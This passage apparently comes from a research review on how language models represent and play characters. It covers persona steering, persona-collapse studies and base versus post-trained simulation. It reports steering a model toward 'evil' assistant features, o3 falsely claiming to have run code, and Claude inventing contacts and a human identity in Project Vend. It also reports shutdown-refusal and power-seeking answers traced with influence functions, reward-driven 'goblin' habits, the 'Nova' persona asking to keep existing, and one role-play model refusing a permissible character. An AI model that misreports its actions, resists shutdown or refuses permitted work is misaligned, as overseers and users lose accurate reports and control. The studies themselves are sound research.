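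Averaging also hides other differences. If two inspectors have the same temperament but only one believes that barns are exempt from tax, their averages will be nearly identical unless one of the 240 questions is about barns. A character's beliefs, memories and plans mostly affect particular answers, so this method is better at detecting a character's manner than what the character thinks. When Lu and colleagues applied their role components to ordinary chat replies, the components explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. They attribute the rest to content and syntax, but a character's opinions would also be part of the content.

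Principal component analysis also describes a cloud of points with straight lines at right angles, whatever the cloud's shape. If a model represented some characters along a curve, the analysis would split the curve into several lines without any indication that it had done so. Lu and colleagues say that their assumption of a linear direction for the Assistant is "likely flawed". Successful steering doesn't show that the representation is linear. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) points out that a push along a straight line can change behaviour even if the network normally relies on something nonlinear.

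The same paper gives a reason to expect that some characters are hard to see in a model's activations. Its experiments trained networks to compute several features of their inputs. Even after the networks had learned all the features, some dominated the activations, depending on how simple they were, how early the network had learned them and how common they were in the data. *Representation biases* (2025) adds that the gap between an easy feature and a hard one narrowed when the network learned the hard one first. A feature's share of the activations is therefore a poor guide to how well the network has learned it. Likeness to the Assistant may be the largest component partly because chat models practice being the Assistant so much, while a rare character that the model plays equally well might barely show up.

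A sparse autoencoder gives a much larger number for the same kind of network. The one that Vetter and colleagues used for Gemma 3 has about 262,000 features, but most have nothing to do with character, so this isn't a count of personas either. Whether the number is small or large depends heavily on the method. The low number of components shows that a few broad contrasts account for most of the differences in manner among familiar types, but it doesn't show how many characters fit between and beyond those types.

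### Steering past the observed range

Steering is a direct way to look beyond the familiar types, because researchers can make α as large as they like. If a direction represents a trait, a large enough α might produce a degree of it that no author ever wrote. This may fail, because the layers after the steered one were trained only on activations that real text produces, and nothing in that training ensured they would respond sensibly to others.

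When Lu and colleagues pushed Llama and Gemma far from the Assistant, both models wrote mystical, poetic prose in a theatrical voice. Gemma, told to be a judge, wrote that it was the gavel and the scales of justice. Qwen, supposed to be a debugger, wrote, "I'm a coder, and I pray to the god of the code". The mystical voice is stranger than most of the prompted roles, but prophets and oracles have spoken like this for centuries. The models moved from one familiar kind of speaker to another, and the quality of their output broke down only when they were pushed harder.

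Vetter and colleagues got a stronger effect with a Gemma 3 feature that responds to requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant. They strengthened the feature as far as they could while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. At the best setting, 62% of answers were misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning the same model on harmful advice. Randomly chosen features in the other three models had almost no such effect, so disturbing the network in an arbitrary direction doesn't explain the result.

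However, the 62% figure measures how often the villain appears, not how villainous he is. As described, the steered model was no more extreme than an ordinary fictional villain. It called itself a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans in cynical language, sometimes adding that they were only hypothetical.

Neither experiment shows exactly when the steering left the observed range. Lu and colleagues scaled their steering to the typical size of a model's activations, not to the distance between the most extreme roles. A character with an unprecedented degree of some trait would have to lie past the most extreme role on the map but short of the point where the text breaks down. Neither group measured the distance between that role and that point.

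## Whether prompted characters differ from one another and match real people

Steering requires access to a model's activations, but most people who want a character describe one in a prompt. Researchers check whether characters with different descriptions behave differently, and whether each one behaves like real people who fit its description. A model can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose that 60% of a country's farmers and 40% of its teachers oppose a new tax. If a model's farmers all oppose the tax and its teachers all support it, the two groups are easy to tell apart, but neither resembles real people. If every character has a 50% chance of opposing the tax, each group is only ten points off, but the farmers and teachers no longer differ.

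### How varied a simulated population is

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, call it *persona collapse* when characters with different descriptions behave alike. They built profiles from 26 attributes, including age, country, occupation, hobbies, criminal record and a low, neutral or high level of each of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They generated 2,000 random combinations and removed those that were incomplete or impossible, such as a five-year-old accountant, which left 1,144. Eight post-trained models, four of them with extra training for role-play, played these characters. In character, each model rated 44 statements about its personality from 1 to 5, judged 131 moral dilemmas and introduced itself three times.

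A character's 44 ratings form a point in a space with 44 dimensions. Xiao and colleagues compared these points with those of 2,058 Americans who had answered the same questionnaire, using three measures:

- *Coverage* is the share of real people who have a simulated character nearby. "Nearby" means no further away than that person's k-th nearest human neighbour, for a fixed k.
- *Uniformity* is H = Σu / (Σu + Σw), where u is the distance from a randomly placed point to the nearest character and w is the distance from a character to its nearest neighbour. Randomly scattered characters give about 0.5. If the characters form tight piles, w is small and u is large, so H approaches 1.
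- *Complexity* estimates how many independent directions the characters vary in, from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Points along a line score 1.

High coverage alone can mislead. In one of their illustrations, a single line of characters winding through the human population achieves a coverage of 0.89. These are the results for people and for six of the models:

| Population | Coverage | Uniformity (H) | Complexity |
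|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
| HER-32B (role-play) | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B (role-play) | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her (role-play) | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

Characters from seven of the eight models clustered more than people did and varied in at most about half as many dimensions. MiniMax-M2-Her's characters varied more than people did, but hardly any of them were near a real person. As the number of characters rose from 50 to 1,100, coverage grew slowly and stayed well below the human level.

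The profiles may explain part of this. If a model's ratings depended only on the five assigned trait levels, its characters would vary in about five dimensions and fall into at most 3⁵, or 243, groups. The seven models that clustered have complexities between 4.6 and 7.3, roughly what we would expect if they followed the trait levels literally and ignored the other 21 attributes. Real people's personalities don't come in three levels, so even if a model followed the profiles perfectly, its characters would look less varied than real people.

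A model's characters could give similar answers on one task and varied answers on another. CoSER-Llama-8B gave the neutral rating 83.7% of the time on the personality questionnaire, but it used the widest range of ratings of any model on the moral dilemmas. Qwen3-4B had the best coverage on personality, yet all its characters gave the same verdict in 17 of the 131 dilemmas.

A character's politics explained at most 0.5% of the variation in the verdicts. The models may still have played the character, because the prompt told them to judge as an impartial observer and asked whether the narrator or other people were in the wrong. Politics may matter just as little among real people, but Xiao and colleagues had no human verdicts to compare.

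In their introductions, the characters stated their gender 89% of the time and their country 86%, but their age only 30% and their social class 23%. These figures come from a keyword search, which misses class when a character conveys it through her job or neighbourhood. MiniMax-M2-Her wrote the most varied introductions, but most of this variety was chance, because three introductions by the same character differed almost as much as three by different characters.

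### Caricature and refusal

The models that followed their assigned traits most closely also exaggerated them. Xiao and colleagues compared characters with high and low levels of a trait using Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. In every model whose ratings correlated above 0.9 with the assigned levels, d was more than 6, and in Qwen3-32B it was 13.7. In research on human personality, d is usually between 0.1 and 0.5, and 2 is considered huge.

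That comparison is too harsh, because those human groups weren't sorted by the trait in question. If people's scores follow a bell curve, the top third and the bottom third differ by a d of about 4.1. By this standard, a d of 6 is a moderate exaggeration, and 13.7 is a gross one, with two groups that don't come close to overlapping.

Extra training for role-play did not bring the characters closer to real people. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on literary characters, which produced CoSER-Llama-8B, reduced coverage from 0.47 to 0.16. Similar fine-tuning reduced Qwen3-32B's coverage from 0.64 to 0.56. HER-32B, which also had reinforcement learning, had lower coverage (0.38) but higher complexity than the fine-tuned version. The reinforcement learning seems to have added variety outside the human range.

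HER-32B also refused to play one of the accountants. It reasonably objected that an accountant would have some education, but it also objected that high neuroticism and low agreeableness "might not align with a stable accounting career". Neurotic, disagreeable accountants exist, and Xiao and colleagues had deliberately kept such profiles. They take the refusal as a sign that the model has stereotyped beliefs about which personalities suit which jobs.

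The paper quotes only this one refusal and doesn't report how often the model refused. A refusal also shows only what the Assistant will agree to write, and the network may be able to write more. The same model might easily produce this accountant when continuing a story in which she is shouting at a client about a missing receipt.

### Whether more detail makes characters more distinct

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, started with characters defined only by age and gender, then added education, decision style and background one at a time. The models answered questions about subjects such as advertising, web design and lifestyle. The researchers averaged each character's activations in the final layer and calculated the average distance between characters. If detail makes characters more distinct, this distance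 should grow, but it shrank in every model:

| Model | Age and gender only | All five attributes | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 4.1 | 3.2 | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B, post-trained | 7.8 | 3.6 | 54% |
| Qwen-72B, base | 9.1 | 6.0 | 35% |
| Qwen-72B, post-trained | 14.4 | 5.9 | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-90B, base | 8.2 | 5.8 | 29% |
| Llama-3.2-90B, post-trained | 14.2 | 6.4 | 55% |

When the researchers described the same attributes in 15 to 2,050 tokens, the distance in the post-trained Qwen-72B stayed between 13.1 and 15.4, so longer prompts were not the cause.

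Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that rich descriptions reduce diversity and that post-training makes the problem worse. However, when the descriptions included all five attributes, the characters in the post-trained models were about as far apart as those in the base models, or slightly further. Diversity fell more in the post-trained models mainly because their young women and old men were much further apart to begin with. Post-training may have exaggerated these simple types, and the extra detail may have reduced the exaggeration.

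The number of characters can also grow while the average distance between them shrinks. Adding education multiplies the number of descriptions, and the new characters can lie between the old ones and still be distinguishable. If each attribute contributes equally to the network's representation of a character, age and gender account for all of it at first but only two fifths once there are five attributes.

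The researchers also tested whether more detailed characters make better predictions, by having groups of characters predict which marketing emails would get many clicks. Characters defined by age and gender were right 70% of the time, compared with 59% for detailed profiles of likely customers. But the groups differed in more than detail. A set of characters of every age is more diverse than a set of typical customers, and averaging over a diverse group often improves a prediction.

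Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured behaviour more directly. They tested 57 attributes in seven pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair consists of a base model and a post-trained version of it, and two of the pairs share a base model. Each question offered two answers, A and B, and they changed one attribute of the character at a time:

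effect = log[p(A)/p(B)] with one value of the attribute − log[p(A)/p(B)] with another value

Placing a statement about a trait inside a full profile reduced its effect in the base models to between 2% and 10% of its effect on its own. For example, if the statement alone raised the probability of an answer from 50% to 73%, then 5% of that effect would raise it to only about 51%.

Some of this loss is expected from conditioning, since the rest of the profile may already imply the trait. But when it doesn't, a loss of 90% or more suggests the model makes little use of the statement. Zhou and colleagues can't rule out that the profile's length or the sentence's position caused the loss, and they warn that effects this small are sensitive to rounding in the computer's arithmetic.

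Their other experiments suggest that how post-training changes a character depends partly on the prompt's wording. They used two versions of the prompt to estimate the factor by which post-training strengthens or weakens each attribute's effect. They multiplied the base model's effects under a new wording by these factors to predict the post-trained model's effects. In all six pairs of models they tested this way, re-estimating the factors for the new wording gave clearly better predictions than reusing the old factors with a single adjustment for overall strength.

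### Whether characters disagree as real groups do

Characters can differ clearly from one another without reproducing the disagreements between the people they represent. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found pairs of demographic groups that disagreed strongly in human data on political opinions, trolley-style moral dilemmas or the attractiveness of websites, and checked whether a model's versions of those groups disagreed to a similar extent. The correlation between human and simulated disagreement ranged from −0.37 for GPT-4o on websites to 0.30 for the base version of Qwen3-8B on political opinions. Selecting only pairs with strong disagreement narrows the range of human disagreement, which tends to weaken a correlation, but it doesn't explain why several correlations were clearly negative.

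Zhou and colleagues gave models the simpler task of identifying which of two groups in American surveys was more likely to give a particular answer. The models were right between 57% and 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers split the real respondents into two halves, the halves agreed with each other 95% of the time.

In six of eight comparisons between versions of the same model, a post-trained version's answers changed more with the persona but matched the surveys less well than the other version's. These post-trained versions did worse mostly because they were overconfident, and adjusting each model's temperature to fit human answers almost eliminated their disadvantage.

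Adjusting the temperature can't correct a model that puts two groups in the wrong order, because it changes how certain the answers are but not which group is more likely to give each one. The base models were no better than the post-trained ones at ordering the groups, and post-training made a significant difference in only one model, which it improved. So post-training exaggerated the differences between groups in these models, but the mistakes about who holds which opinion were mostly there before it.

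### Base models and post-trained models as simulated people

Xiao and colleagues tested only post-trained models, so their results don't show how much of the collapse comes from post-training. Kang and colleagues compared base models with their own post-trained versions on a different task, writing a person's next message in a real conversation. The base models were given a plain transcript to continue, and the post-trained models were given the same transcript with an instruction to continue it as the user. The conversations came from Reddit, two collections of people's chats with AI systems (WildChat and LMSYS-Chat), and two sets of dialogues with a practical goal, such as booking restaurants and other services (MultiWOZ) or planning a trip (DialOp).

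One measure was *perplexity*, the exponential of the average −log p per token. A model with a perplexity of 13 is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing between 13 equally likely tokens. On Reddit, the base version of Qwen3-14B had a perplexity of 13.3 on people's messages and 21.2 on its own. The post-trained version had a perplexity of 86.0 on people's messages and 3.3 on its own, so its predictions of what the user would say were confident but usually wrong. For a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, perplexity on people's messages rose only from 10.7 to 13.4 after post-training.

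The other main measure, *MAUVE*, compares a large set of people's messages with a large set of the model's. Software converts each message into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and then sorts the messages into groups of similar ones. Let P be the distribution of people's messages over these groups and Q the distribution of the model's. The method mixes the two in varying proportions,

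R = λP + (1 − λ)Q

and calculates KL(P ‖ R), which is large when the model misses things that people say, and KL(Q ‖ R), which is large when the model writes things that people rarely say. Comparing each distribution with a mixture keeps both numbers finite even if the model never writes a message in some group. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the two numbers trace a curve, and the area under a rescaled version of it is the score. A score of 1 means that the two sets are indistinguishable. A model that repeats one perfectly human message would still score badly, because it would miss nearly everything else people say.

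These are the ranges for six pairs of models:

| Conversations | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.96–0.97 | 0.41–0.90 |
| WildChat | 0.86–0.97 | 0.46–0.87 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 0.82–0.95 | 0.59–0.83 |
| MultiWOZ (bookings) | 0.62–0.71 | 0.35–0.75 |
| DialOp (trip planning) | 0.46–0.64 | 0.08–0.49 |

The base models did better in nearly every pair, though two post-trained Qwen2.5 models slightly beat their base versions on bookings. The base models also wrote more varied replies. When each model wrote eight replies to the same Reddit conversation, the base models produced the equivalent of 6.2 to 6.5 distinct replies, while the post-trained models produced 3.3 to 5.1.

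Post-trained models recite a character's description instead of acting on it when the occasion arises. In one conversation about planning a trip, the simulated traveller had a private list of preferences, and the other speaker began by asking how they were. The real traveller and the base model both said they were fine. The post-trained model said so too, but then asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Post-trained models averaged between 2.8 and 6.6 preferences per message, compared with 0.9 for people. This recitation may also be why the characters in the personality test were so extreme.

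Kang and colleagues report that base models sometimes write something irrelevant and, in long conversations, lose track of what the person wants. One base model, continuing as a user who had asked a chatbot whether it was ChatGPT-4, wrote "How can we make you the me?" The researchers therefore had a base model write several candidate messages and a post-trained model choose one without editing it. This combination scored at least 0.92 on Reddit. On bookings, it scored 0.87 with one base model and 0.40 with another, so it does not work reliably.

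This task also requires little ability to play a character. The earlier conversation contains a lot of evidence about the speaker, and MAUVE compares sets of texts as a whole, so a model could score well without matching any particular person. Xiao and colleagues left out base models because they can't reliably play a persona when instructed to. A base model may therefore be better at imitating the whole range of people who write online but worse at portraying a specific person on request.

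Post-training also made models less like people in other comparisons. According to Kang and colleagues, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) shows that base models stay closer to human behaviour in social-science applications. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compares how a person, a base model and its post-trained version continue the same opening, and reports that post-training moves the text away from human writing. One of its measures is how much of the text matches a large collection of human writing word for word, which could fall considerably without any change in a character's opinions.

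But base models also show some of the same failures. Their characters became more alike as descriptions grew richer, and they were often wrong about how groups differ. In a related failure, simulated people's personality traits correlate with each other more strongly than real people's do. Kang and colleagues suggest a reason. Personality affects word choice everywhere, so the training text contains plenty of evidence about each trait. But to learn how two traits go together, a model needs text that shows a person's manner along with two descriptions of that person, which is much rarer. This explanation is unconfirmed. If it is right, a model will portray anxious people and disagreeable people more accurately than it reproduces how often someone is both.

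### Life stories instead of lists

When a base model can't follow an instruction to play someone, researchers can put a long first-person life story before the questions, and the model continues it by answering as the narrator. Zhou and colleagues cite Moon and colleagues (2024), who found that rich backstories brought the distribution of a model's answers closer to that of real people, and Park and colleagues (2024), who used interviews to simulate particular individuals. Kang and colleagues found that short samples of a person's own conversation can also condition a base model on a persona.

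A story may succeed where a long profile fails because, unlike a list of 26 attributes, it resembles the model's training text. A single incident can also give evidence of several traits. If a woman describes returning a lost wallet and then arguing about the size of the reward, we learn about her honesty, her temper and perhaps her finances. A story about the neurotic, disagreeable accountant could convey her personality without using either adjective, so the prompt would not contain a contradictory list of traits.

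Length and narrative style alone don't seem to be enough. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues added more than a thousand tokens of elaboration to existing characters, agreement with human moral judgments hardly changed, falling from 0.82 to 0.78 for the best character and staying at 0.43 or slightly above for the worst. The added text kept each character's attributes the same, whereas a real person's life story contains facts that no short list of attributes implies.

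### Characters that models play badly

Researchers have known for some time that language models have difficulty portraying people whose combination of traits defies stereotypes. In 2024, Liu, Diab and Fried tested personas whose opinions are unusual for their group, such as political liberals who want higher military spending. Models were about 10% harder to steer toward these personas than toward ones with more typical opinions, and sometimes fell back on the stereotype. These models were much weaker than today's.

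In the mixture picture, a persona such as a liberal who supports military spending starts with low odds, but one explicit sentence in the prompt should be enough to overcome them. A model that still writes the typical liberal is giving that sentence too little weight, and it must already be able to write both a liberal and a supporter of military spending. Models have only modest difficulty with such personas, which suggests that they can usually combine the two traits.

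*Too Good to Be Bad* (2025) tested models on characters at four moral levels, from paragons to villains, and found that models played the less moral characters less well. They had particular trouble with deceitful and manipulative characters, and often replaced scheming with open aggression. Post-training is a likely cause, because it discourages deceit and manipulation in the Assistant. Fine-tuning and steering can easily bring out villains, so the network evidently contains them. But the villains in those experiments were mostly open about their malice, so they don't show that the network can write a subtle villain.

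Models also struggle to play people who know little. Kang and colleagues argue, without measuring it, that both base and post-trained models have trouble setting aside what they know. A model can reproduce many typical human mistakes, but it makes them less often than people do, so it is a poor stand-in for a pupil who is learning fractions. A modern model is also a poor stand-in for a banker who must not know about the crash of 1929.

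They are exploring a second model that estimates how likely such a person is to know something, and accepts a correct answer only with that probability. If 30% of ten-year-olds can add fractions, the simulated pupil would be allowed to do so 30% of the time. But a real pupil who can't add a half and a third probably can't add a quarter and a fifth either. Unless the second model keeps track of earlier answers, the simulated pupil will add fractions correctly on some questions and fail on similar ones.

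### A billion descriptions

The scale of existing persona collections suggests a much wider range. Ge and colleagues (2024) generated a billion descriptions of people from web text for their collection, Persona Hub. *OpenCharacter* (2025) expanded similar descriptions into full character profiles and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on dialogues with those characters. The model's role-play scores on characters outside its training data were comparable to GPT-4o's.

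The OpenCharacter result is evidence against replay, because the model could play characters that were not in its fine-tuning data. However, a new character need not have any new traits. The fine-tuning data may not include a beekeeper who collects stamps, but the model could play him by recombining what it learned about beekeepers and stamp collectors in pretraining.

The number of descriptions in Persona Hub is a poor measure of the number of distinct characters. People often use the descriptions to vary the content of training data, for example by asking for a mathematics problem that suits each persona. A chemist's problem will be about reaction rates and a beekeeper's about hives, so a long list of personas produces a wide range of subjects. But the chemist and the beekeeper might give identical answers if asked whether they would return a lost wallet.

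Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that Persona Hub's characters were 6.8 apart on average in the activations of the post-trained Qwen-72B, compared with 14.4 for characters defined only by age and gender. The characters in Nvidia's Nemotron-Personas, which have 22 attributes each, were 5.2 apart. Average distance measures how spread out the characters are, but not how many there are.

Counting the distinguishable characters would require an observer to work out from a character's behaviour which description produced it. If the observer could narrow a billion descriptions down to a thousand candidates each time, the collection would contain about a million distinguishable characters. The count would also depend on the test used. A single question with five possible ratings can separate at most five groups. The 44-item questionnaire allows 5⁴⁴, or about 6 × 10³⁰, different sets of ratings,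 which is far more than a billion. The observer would also have to test each character repeatedly, because otherwise a model that answered at random would appear to have a different character for every description.

### What a test can detect about a character

Many of these studies use survey answers because they are easy to compare with those of real people. But the answers record what a character says about herself, and she may act differently. Kang and colleagues point out that training text contains people's words but no direct record of their actions, and that stated intentions predict behavior poorly. How researchers read the answers also matters. Zhou and colleagues used the probabilities of the first token, which they note can differ from the answer a model would write.

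Perplexity, MAUVE and counts of distinct replies mostly measure how characters talk and what they talk about. These measures would pick up the difference in speech between a cheerful tax inspector and a dour one, but could easily miss that both decide a case the same way. They could also give similar scores to two people who write short, informal messages but disagree about everything.

Model judges can assess a whole scene, including whether a villain's plan is cunning, but they have their own preferences, as human judges do. Kang and colleagues discuss a test in which people chose a GPT model as the human 70% of the time. They object that judges who couldn't tell the two apart would have chosen the model 50% of the time, so these judges could tell them apart but mislabelled them. A model that always gives the most human-seeming reply could win every such comparison without any variety in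 its replies. Kang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which training a model to score well with a judge made it assign lower probabilities to what people had actually said.

Testing the same character in several ways would catch more of these failures. The accountant should describe herself as anxious and quarrelsome, and her emails should sound that way to someone who hasn't read her profile. When a client sends her a column of figures that adds up correctly, she should recheck it and then complain about the format.

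## What deployed assistants reveal about where their traits come from

Most people who use a chatbot never give it a character to play, so they talk to its default character, the Assistant. Occasionally it does something that neither the user nor the developer wanted, such as claiming to own a laptop. Reports of such incidents show how the default character can behave, but they lack controls, and people mostly share the strangest ones. If a service sends a billion replies a day, a one-in-a-million reply occurs a thousand times daily, so one screenshot shows almost nothing about how the assistant usually behaves.

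### Traits that look borrowed

When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it answered that "our ancestors" evolved to seek it out. They attribute the word "our" to the human personas in its pretraining text, but did not trace the answer to particular documents. "Our ancestors" may also be just a stock phrase that the model learned along with the explanation, since nearly everyone who explains human evolution uses it.

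Marks and colleagues cite work by Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), who found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. It also described mishaps, such as miscopying a number that had wrapped onto a second line. A stock phrase can't explain these details. Programmers tell similar stories online, and those are a likely source, though nobody has traced the connection. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* suggests that reinforcement learning may have rewarded the model for using software tools successfully and sometimes counted faked uses as successes. Both explanations could be right, with the rewards accounting for the claim to have run code and human writing accounting for the brand of computer.

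Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a longer episode, from an experiment with Andon Labs in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. On 31 March 2025, the model invented a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When an employee pointed out that there was no Sarah, it threatened to find another supplier. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' fictional address. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. This behaviour stopped after the model invented a meeting in which Anthropic's security staff told it that someone had modified it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was human.

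The address must ultimately come from the television series, but the blazer has many possible sources. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode. The prompt may have contributed by making the model the owner of a vending machine, with a name, an email address and a home office, all of which suggest a human shopkeeper. The prompt also included the line "You are a digital agent", but weeks of business correspondence could have outweighed it.

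In another case, Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants, and wrote the start of its private reasoning themselves: "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips". An AI that makes paperclips at humanity's expense is a thought experiment popularised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal, and propose that the model took it from stories and discussions about AI. But the opening they wrote already gave the Assistant a secret goal, so the model only had to supply a plausible one. The answer is therefore poor evidence about what the Assistant tries to do in ordinary use, though it is good evidence about which stories the model knows.

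### Assistants that name the wrong maker

Some assistants say that another company made them. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) gives early examples, including Google's Gemini-Pro claiming in Chinese to be Baidu's Wenxin. *Just Ask* (2026) questioned 41 models, and 11 of them named the wrong developer at least once. Five named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic; some named more than one. Most of the false claims in *STEMMA* (2026) also named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google as the developer.

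*Just Ask* suggests, based on the counts, that many companies fine-tune their models on text from these leading developers, but the counts also fit two other explanations. One is that the web contains a lot of text in which an assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT. The other is that a company can build its assistant on another company's open model, in which case the name may come with the weights. This could be why a model from TNG Tech gave the name DeepSeek.

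The wording of the question also matters. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about its identity as though it were Claude. It typically agreed, and occasionally specified that it was Claude 3 Opus. A tendency to accept any name a user suggests can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini and a version of ChatGPT both accepted Claude more readily than other names.

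Wrong names are stronger evidence of borrowing than a phrase like "our ancestors", because names are arbitrary. A model can't work out by general reasoning that it should call itself Claude. The name must have come from some text in its training, even if nobody knows which.

### Tracing answers to training documents

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, developed a way to search for the text behind an answer. An *influence function* estimates how much more probable an answer would become if developers added a given document to the training data. In simplified form,

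influence ≈ aᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ d

Here d is the change to the weights that would make the document more probable, and a is the change that would make the answer more probable. If the two point in similar directions, the document supports the answer. The matrix G corrects for differences in how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight, and λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable.

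They applied this to three answers from an early version of Anthropic's assistant. In one, it refused to consent to being shut down. In another, it planned a paperclip factory that would defend itself against attempts to stop production. In the third, it said its goal was to become superintelligent and acquire resources.

For a model with 52 billion parameters, the documents that most influenced the shutdown answer were largely science fiction about AI systems with humanlike feelings, often including a wish to survive. The most influential was a scene in which the spaceship computer Hal regrets that its crew can't stay. Another influential text was about a man close to death in a desert and had no AI in it. For the other two answers, nearly all the most influential documents were articles about the dangers of powerful AI.

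In a model with 810 million parameters, by contrast, the documents with the most influence merely shared words with the answers. One text that influenced the shutdown refusal was about Anglican churches "existing under their own authority". Another, which influenced the answer about superintelligence, was advice on running a Minecraft server that mentioned gathering resources and defending oneself against hostile players.

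Grosse and colleagues found no near-copies of the answers in the training data. They conclude that the large model imitated its sources at an abstract level, and they see no need to suppose it was planning how to survive. They call their evidence against planning weak, because a general planning ability might draw on so many documents that none would stand out.

Their method also has limits. They could search only a fraction of the training data, and they analysed the pretrained models although the assistant had also been fine-tuned. An influence function estimates the effect of a small change to a finished model, so it could miss how the network first came to represent such characters, and it doesn't show that the answer would disappear if the documents had never existed.

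Vetter and colleagues, who matched misaligned persona features to web documents, added a control that most of these cases lack. They had GPT-4o-mini write one set of requests and replies based on the matched documents and another based on randomly chosen documents. After fine-tuning on the first set, 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 4.0% after the second. The content of the matched documents therefore made a difference, but without the random set, a researcher might have attributed the entire effect to it.

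### Behaviour with no obvious model

When asked "Is 3 + 5 = 8?", Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its private reasoning but told the user it was incorrect, then said it was correct and apologised. People rarely contradict themselves like this, so Marks and colleagues consider whether the model was portraying a character at all. Their best guess is that it was portraying an ordinary character badly. The model strongly tends to answer "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, perhaps because they look like trick questions, but it also represents the Assistant as knowledgeable. These two traits conflict when the correct answer is "Yes", which might explain why the model contradicted itself.

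This explanation is reasonable here, but it could account for almost any inhuman behaviour by calling it a poor imitation of a human. It is more useful if it makes predictions. If the "No" habit causes the contradiction, training the model out of the habit should remove the contradiction, and other contradictions should also come from pairs of conflicting tendencies.

Some models' private reasoning contains odd wording that is harder to match to any speaker. In an example that OpenAI published, a model's reasoning about whether anyone would notice it breaking a rule included the words "They can inspect vantage of conversation". English speakers don't use "vantage" this way. Interconnects attributes o3's strange language to reinforcement learning, which improved its results without any scalable way to fix its wording. If the reward depends only on the final answer, nothing stops the language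 from drifting. One example can't show whether "vantage" has a consistent private meaning or is simply a slip. Collecting every use of the word and asking readers to predict the next one would help settle this.

Reinforcement learning caused at least one odd habit that a developer has investigated in detail. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company later found that two thirds of the mentions were in replies to users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy", which produced only 2.5% of all replies. In 76% of the datasets the company checked, a reward meant to encourage this personality had given higher scores to replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins. As the habit grew under the Nerdy prompt, it also grew at nearly the same relative rate in replies without the prompt.

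Goblins are common in fantasy and playful enthusiasts are common online, so both were already familiar to the model from its training data. The reward determined how often goblins appeared in its replies, and training spread them to conversations where the model wasn't playing a nerd. Someone who read only the replies could have traced the goblins to fantasy novels but would have missed why they were becoming more common.

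### Two Claudes in conversation

When Anthropic set copies of Claude Opus 4 to talk to each other, the conversations tended to become spiritual. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, a researcher who read the transcripts recalls that the conversations turned almost immediately to consciousness and philosophy, then to spirals of gratitude, and finally to something like bliss. Kyle Fish, who studies AI welfare at Anthropic, told interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that they included Sanskrit terms, spiritual emojis and pages left blank except for full stops. Even some conversations that began with hostility became spiritual.

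*Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?* quotes Anthropic's statement, in the system card published with the model, that the behaviour emerged without intentional training. The behaviour appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests, including some in which the model had a harmful task.

The themes have many precedents. A line such as "All gratitude in one spiral", from the sample in Stuff's *AI models might be drawn to spiritual bliss* (2025), would fit on many websites about meditation. The regular progression has no such obvious source, because human conversations seldom end this way. Two people would probably change the subject first. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the progression to an AI system repeatedly copying a picture until the result is a caricature. If each reply were 5% more effusive than the one before, the conversation would be more than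 11 times as effusive after 50 replies as at the start.

On this account, an unusual situation amplifies an ordinary tendency of the Assistant. The trait could still become stronger than in anything people have written, which would be a modest case of extrapolation. Researchers could test the account by measuring Claude's tendency in single replies and checking whether it predicts how fast Claude drifts.

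Also in 2025, users of different chatbots reported meeting a persona, often called Nova, that claimed to be conscious, said it wanted to go on existing and asked them to spread the word. The theme could have come from stories about machines that become conscious, and a user who hopes to find a hidden mind gives the model evidence that the conversation is such a story. The similarity between models from different companies suggests a shared source, such as web text, but post-training could also explain it, since companies train their assistants in similar ways.

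The reports are also a biased sample. A persona that asked users to delete the conversation and never mention it would appear in few reports, however often it occurred. Nova's frequency in public reports therefore reflects its appeal to readers as well as how likely the models are to produce it.

### How earlier assistants enter the training data

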